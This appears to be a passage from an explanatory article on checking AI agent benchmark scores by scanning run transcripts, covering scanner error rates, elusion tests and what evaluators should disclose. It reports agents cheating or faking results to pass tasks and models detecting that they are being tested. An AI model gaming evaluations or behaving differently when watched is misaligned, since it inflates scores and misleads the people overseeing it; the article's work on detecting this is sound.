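Software now makes this kind of search easier to organise. Docent, made by the research organisation Transluce, is one of the tools that Kirgis and colleagues used on τ-Bench. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a typical search, in which a model reads each transcript separately and uses a written rule to judge, for example, whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A second step groups the answers. The model reads every transcript, but the person still has to trust its answers.

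The AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a similar tool that the institute built with Meridian Labs. Its "scanners" look for things such as refusals, failed commands, or signs that a model has detected that it is being tested. The institute advises researchers to read some transcripts themselves before designing a scanner, and then to compare some of its results with human judgements. For subjective questions, such as whether an output was harmful, several people may need to label the same transcripts.

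Neither of the institute's two accounts gives an error rate for its scanners, but the Hugging Face investigation provides one rough figure. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which three to six were real. So few false alarms hardly matter when someone can check all ten cases. Missed cases are a bigger concern, and the search for faked results missed several that the investigators found in other ways.

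Cheating that a scanner misses inflates a model's score. Suppose a model passes 500 of 1,000 runs, but 100 of the passes involved cheating. If the scanner catches 80 of those and flags no honest passes, the corrected score is 42%, compared with a true score of 40%. The evaluator can look for the remaining 20 with an elusion test, which checks a random sample of the 420 passes that the scanner cleared. A sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one pass that involved cheating.

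Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing a scanner on transcripts that weren't used to design it, and comparing how often the behaviour occurs in passing and failing runs. If nearly all the cheating happened in failing runs, it can't have raised the score much.

They consider the objection that if models judge the logs, somebody must still judge those models. They answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a text is much easier than completing a long task, so a model that is an unreliable agent may still be good at reading logs. This seems right for narrow questions, where a person can check the passage the model cites. It is less convincing for open-ended accounts of what hundreds of agents did and why, which is where the Hugging Face investigators had the most trouble.

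### What an evaluation report would have to publish

To check a score, outsiders need more than the traces. The table lists what each kind of disclosure would allow them to do.

| What the evaluator publishes | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| The result of every run, including any left out, with a label for cheating | Recalculate the score under a different counting rule |
| The agent's instructions, tools, and limits on time and tokens | Judge whether it had a fair chance, and repeat the test |
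| The tasks and the grading code | Look for tests that reject correct answers or accept wrong ones |
| Full traces, with the grader's decisions | Check whether a pass was earned and dispute a label |
| The rule for detecting cheating and its error rates against human labels | Estimate how much cheating remains undetected |

METR's post showed how much the counting rule mattered, which readers could not have learned from a single score. Outsiders could recalculate all three estimates from the first row of the table, but they would need the traces to check whether METR had labelled the runs correctly.

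Some benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to publish their logs, and Kirgis and colleagues want developers to publish logs routinely when they release a model. Open material lets people find the same faults independently. After finishing their work on τ-Bench, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that another group had already reported many of the same problems. They suggest a public register of each benchmark's known faults, so that people who rely on a score can look them up.

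Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. Public tasks can end up in training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, and traces may contain trade secrets, personal data or working attack methods. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. An evaluator could also deposit digital fingerprints of all its traces and let an outsider choose a random sample to read in full. If the outsider then published the tasks in that sample, the evaluator would have to replace only those tasks.

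Even when outside evaluators get controlled access, what the public learns depends on the terms of that access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change the post's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

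OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the Hugging Face report. It limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private version, and they paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers can't verify that statement, but they at least know who could remove material and what kind. Evaluators who publish only a score should disclose as much about what they withhold.
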